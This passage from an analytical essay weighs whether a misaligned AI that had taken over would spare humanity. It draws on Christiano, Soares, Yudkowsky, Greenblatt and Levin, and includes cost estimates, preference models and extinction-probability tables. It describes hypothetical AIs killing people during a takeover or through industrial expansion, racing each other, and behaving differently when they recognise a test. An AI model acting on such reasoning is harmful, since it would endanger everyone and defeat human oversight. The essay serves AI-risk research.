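To test whether an agent is indifferent to others, the experimenters could tell it that a simulated village runs its water pumps on the credits in X. They would keep the fee at 50 and raise the amount in X from 60 credits to 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If the agent leaves 100 credits alone but takes 1,000, it would give up a gain of 50 points to spare the village, but not a gain of 950. This would put rough limits on the agent's *Δ*, which Thorstad's questions to GPT-4o could not measure.

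Six trials per condition would be too few. The experimenters would need about 200 runs at each fee to distinguish reliably between an agent that opens X 10 per cent of the time and one that opens it 20 per cent. They would also have to disguise the test, because an agent that recognised it might spare a village it would otherwise have left without water.

Even a clear result would only show how the agent responds to prices it was given. An AI deciding whether to mine a planet would have to estimate the costs itself, for a project that would take years and use machines nobody has built. However, every prediction from conversion costs relies on the formal models' assumption that the agent has a single fixed target, and the experiment could test this. If merely rewording the instructions greatly changes the highest fee the agent will pay for X, the agent does not have such a target.

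## What cost arguments do to estimates of human survival

Nobody has measured what an AI would give up to spare people, so researchers have to estimate it by argument. They mostly agree that an AI that had taken over and could build in space would need to give up only a tiny share of its resources to spare people. They disagree about whether it would have any reason to do so.

### A small price and a missing motive

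In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers only an AI that doesn't care about people at all. This AI would have uses for what people need, such as sunlight. It would also have a motive for killing them unrelated to materials, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them all.

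A commenter replied that watching people would also take little energy, because several AI guards per person would use much less than the person needs to live. Even if the guards used a hundred times what the person needs, or 10 kilowatts per person, guarding 8 billion people would take 8 × 10¹³ watts, about two ten-trillionths of the Sun's output. But that is four times as much power as people use today, so an AI still confined to the Earth could not easily supply it.

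In his reply to Soares, Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Most of this gain comes from speed, since keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI down by about a month. Ord's figure for the loss from a month's delay, 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies, is within that range. When the gain is this small, even a very weak preference decides whether the AI kills people, and an AI that slightly disliked them might kill them for that reason alone.

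Christiano also points out how much people spend on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Most societies would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion. Earth receives a fraction of the Sun's light equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that doesn't mean he will send it to you. If he spent it on an expensive cookie, the explanation would mostly be that he wanted the cookie, not that he was rich. Giving money away at random would not help you, because he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that to spend it on.

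*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a low cost is not enough reason to do something. Hardly anyone keeps a pile of 41 stones at home or feeds sugar to the nearest anthill, although both would cost next to nothing. Human bodies use 800 gigawatts, and an AI would spend that power on people only if it cared more about the result than about anything else it could do with the power.

Commenters discussing *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. That is 0.06 per cent of his fortune and more than a million times $77, so it would have been correct to expect such a rich man to give a little to the less fortunate. But he presumably cared about the causes he chose, which is Yudkowsky's point. The analogy is a good answer to people who think the size of the solar system will protect us from an AI that doesn't care, but it doesn't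 answer Christiano, who thinks the AI may care a little.

### Three kinds of preference, one price

Suppose sparing people delays an AI's expansion by a month and has no other downside for the AI. At Ord's figure of three galaxies lost per year of delay, the AI would lose a quarter of a galaxy. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is 25 billion stars, or about three for every person alive. Whether the AI accepts the loss depends on the form of its preferences.

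A fully indifferent AI gives human survival a score of zero, so it won't wait a month, or even a minute.

Another AI might add a fixed amount to its score for each living person. In an example from a commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the AI loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing everyone would lose it 8 billion points, as much as it gains from 8 million stars, so it would give up the whole solar system to keep people alive. But if delay loses it three galaxies a year, it would lose 8 million stars in 14 minutes, so it would not wait a month to keep them alive. It would wait that long only if it valued each person at more than three stars, rather than a thousandth of one.

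A third AI might set aside a share of its resources for people. A share of one billionth would allow a delay of about five years.

| The AI's preference | Longest delay it accepts to spare people |
|---|---|
| Indifferent | None |
| Values each person at a thousandth of a star | 14 minutes |
| Values each person at ten stars | About three months |
| Sets aside a trillionth of its resources for people | About two days |
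| Sets aside a billionth of its resources for people | About five years |

If the AI discovered that it could reach a hundred times as many galaxies, it would lose a hundred times as many for each year of delay. An AI that valued each person at ten stars would then wait only about a day, while one that set aside a billionth of what it could reach would still wait five years.

One critic of Greenblatt objects that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a small share of resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1 per cent of the pantry with apples. Similarly, a galaxy is an enormous amount of useful material even if it is only a billionth of what the AI can reach. The critic thinks the AI would spare people only if something else in its preferences favoured variety or made further galaxies less valuable to it.

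Suppose an AI divides its resources, using *x* for its main aims and *y* for people, and let *w* be a small number. If its score is *x* + *wy*, it does best by devoting nothing to people. But if its score is (1 − *w*) ln *x* + *w* ln *y*, it does best by devoting the share *w* to them, because each further unit used for its main aims adds less than the one before.

Greenblatt answers that he is not assuming diminishing returns. He uses "slight caring" to mean caring enough to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He accepts that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive. But he thinks people often have other kinds of motives, and suggests that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

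The example is convincing about people, because most of them treat killing as forbidden and don't ask what they could buy with the proceeds. An AI might learn the same attitude from them, but the fact that sparing humans would take few resources doesn't make it more likely to learn that attitude.

### Would it care in the right way?

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) collects an exchange between Christiano and Soares about how likely an AI is to be slightly nice. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of weak agents that already exist. He estimates that people would spend more than a millionth of their resources on this, while an AI would need to spend only about a trillionth of its resources. Since people are the only intelligent species we have observed, he finds it strange to be confident that AI will be a million times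 less kind. He adds that developers train AI to imitate people, who are known to be kind, and that kindness is a useful strategy during training.

Christiano takes seriously the counterargument that evolution shaped people's kindness before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agrees that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually stop being kind.

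Soares accepts that a trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough to give people an enjoyable future if the AI used it in precisely the right way, but he doubats that it would. He thinks that people who met a young alien civilisation would try to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of simply giving it what it wanted. An AI might likewise treat people according to its own ideas of what is good for them.

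The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* An AI might grant every wish, and humanity would then die out the first time somebody wished for it. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Even people who want to preserve nature might remove the parasites that cause the most pain, so an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also change some things about it.

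Christiano replies that if you are trying to help someone and they regard your help as no better than murder, you try something else. This is a good reply to the crudest examples, because an AI that cared about people's preferences could ask people what they want. It is less convincing about gradual change, where Soares describes people agreeing to each of a long series of steps and ending up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

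Oliver Habryka expects an AI's idea of kindness to change as it learns more. Many people stopped caring what the gods of the sky wanted when they no longer believed in them. An AI might similarly conclude that the people who happen to be alive are not special. Greenblatt objects that, if this reasoning also applies to humans, people who thought for long enough would choose to end human life, which he finds implausible.

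### When slight concern is not enough

In his notes, Greenblatt compares three ways of sparing people:

- Keeping them only as *uploads*, which are working digital copies of their brains, might cost the AI about a trillionth of its resources.
- Keeping them physically alive, perhaps in shelters on a ruined Earth, would cost more. The delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, which he puts at well under a billionth.
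- Preserving the Earth would cost more again, but probably still less than a billionth.

These figures are consistent with Ord's, since a billionth corresponds to a delay of about five years. The figure for uploads, a trillionth, is the most doubtful because it allows less than two days to collect and scan 8 billion people. In a later discussion, Greenblatt himself said that the delays for scanning people and for sheltering them seemed comparable.

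Greenblatt gives three conditions under which an AI could care slightly about people and still let its industry kill them. One is impatience. He thinks slight concern would not be enough to protect people if a month's delay reduced the value of the AI's plans by much more than a millionth. An AI that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would lose about 0.4 per cent in a month, which is 4,000 times as much. But he adds that an impatient AI would also gain less from taking over, and would be more willing to accept a deal with people instead.

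A race between AIs could increase how much an AI loses by sparing humans. Suppose two equally strong AIs will divide the reachable universe in proportion to the industry each has built, and both industries double every month. If one AI pauses for a month to move people to safety, it ends up with a third of the universe instead of half. If both pause for a month, each still gets half and loses almost nothing. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he thinks a long fight over resources is unlikely. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that competing AIs would reach an agreement before their industry killed everyone.

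An AI with a slight wish to spare humans might also never get round to acting on it. People and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny wishes unrelated to their other work, because the arrangements take more effort than the wish is worth. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely for an AI that is reorganising all of industry anyway. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* argues that even working out how much sunlight to leave would probably take more computing than the sunlight was worth. This is hard to believe, since the sunlight reaching the Earth provides about 8,500 times as much power as people use in total today.

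Eli Tyre, another contributor, thinks an AI's slight concern for people might disappear before it could help anyone. If AIs build new AIs over many generations, those best at seizing resources will spread, and small amounts of caring may be lost. Greenblatt replies that an AI can care about people a little and still do whatever it needs to stay in power. Competition would then remove the caring only if saving people took a lot of resources, as it might in an all-out race.

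All of these cases involve an AI that already has power. Slight concern for people does even less to protect them during the takeover itself. Suppose killing most of humanity would raise an AI's chance of success by one percentage point. Its expected gain would be 1 per cent of everything it could hope for, which is ten million times as much as a billionth of it. Even if sparing people after the takeover would take few resources, the AI would still have a strong reason to kill them during it.

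### From prices to percentages

Greenblatt estimates what would happen if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, without estimating how likely that is. He excludes cases where AIs gained power through deals with people and largely honoured them. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying. He also counts uploading as death, unless the person would accept it on reflection. He defines extinction as a takeover that leaves everyone dead in this sense within 300 years.

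He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care slightly about people, or they might expect someone else, such as aliens they meet later, to reward them for sparing people. In a comment, he guessed that such trade accounts for about 60 per cent of his confidence and the AIs' own kindness for 40 per cent.

He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70. He makes two small adjustments in people's favour, one for a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care much more, by over one part in a thousand, and one because they might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

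| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die, including extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| AIs that want people dead or changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

Together these give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects an average of 35 per cent of people to die. Across all cases, an average of about half of everyone now living would therefore die.

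The amount of resources needed to spare people affects only one figure in this calculation, the 20 per cent chance that a small motive is not enough. If sparing people took a thousandth of the resources, that figure might fall to almost nothing, but the 15 per cent chance that the AIs have no such motive would stay the same. By these figures, reducing the resources needed could remove at most about half of the danger from industrial expansion.

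The result depends much more on the 85 per cent chance that the AI cares at least slightly about people. The commenter who proposed the example with 1,000 points per star follows the same reasoning but puts this chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The commenter attributes about 1 per cent to preferences learned in training, because developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. Most of the rest comes from possible trade with aliens. Using 10 to 15 per cent in Greenblatt's calculation, with the other numbers unchanged, raises the chance that industry kills a large fraction of people to around 90 per cent.

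### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, another critic of Greenblatt's estimate, disagrees about how deaths would be distributed. Levin expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and gives these overall odds, which include the chance that no takeover happens:

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI kills less than 1% of people | 63% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% | 8% |
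| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

Levin concludes that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50.

One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, and would either win early or become enough of a threat that the AI exterminated them. Another is that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals, for example, can keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths rise steeply. Levin also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. About half of fatal airliner accidents kill everybody on board, and only a small minority kill a middling proportion, because few combinations of speed and angle kill some passengers but not all.

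The argument about resistance is strong for an AI that people can still threaten, but weaker for one so powerful that resistance hardly hinders it. Such an AI could shelter some people and neglect the rest, and if it sheltered a billion, seven billion would die. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would compare the resources its options require at all, because current systems that defy people are often confused or irrational when they do. If that is right, people would not be safe even if sparing them took very few resources.

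These percentages are judgements, not measurements. Greenblatt describes his 2025 notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. Two years earlier, he put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, with a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which gives a 33 per cent chance of extinction. He later lowered the 50 per cent to about 20 per cent, and his 2025 notes give 25 per cent for extinction alone. He changed his estimates because he revised his view of the arguments, as Soares did after talking to Christiano, and not because of any experiment.

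The estimates are still useful for finding out what people disagree about. Greenblatt, Levin and the more pessimistic commenter could all agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing humans and would still give very different odds of survival.

### Alive without power

People who survived an AI takeover would still be out of power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AI development continues on its present course, people will likely live on, perhaps very comfortably, while AIs keep nearly all other resources. A superintelligence could give people an excellent life with the resources of a single star. But people could never grow beyond what that star supports, and the limit would tighten in the distant future as usable energy ran out everywhere.

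In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that confining humanity to a terrarium, when it could have filled the stars, would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Greenblatt agrees that the future would probably be much less good even if nobody died. He doesn't think people should act very differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 per cent rather than 90.

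A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* objects that this outcome depends on a fragile balance, because AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out and AIs that valued them slightly more would share real power. The preference types above suggest that the range between these is fairly wide. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for people could spare them, and one that set aside a thousandth would still keep 99.9 per cent for itself. Its concern could therefore grow a millionfold without giving people much say over the future. An AI that valued each person at a fixed number of stars might give them even less, because once they were safe it would gain nothing by handing over more.
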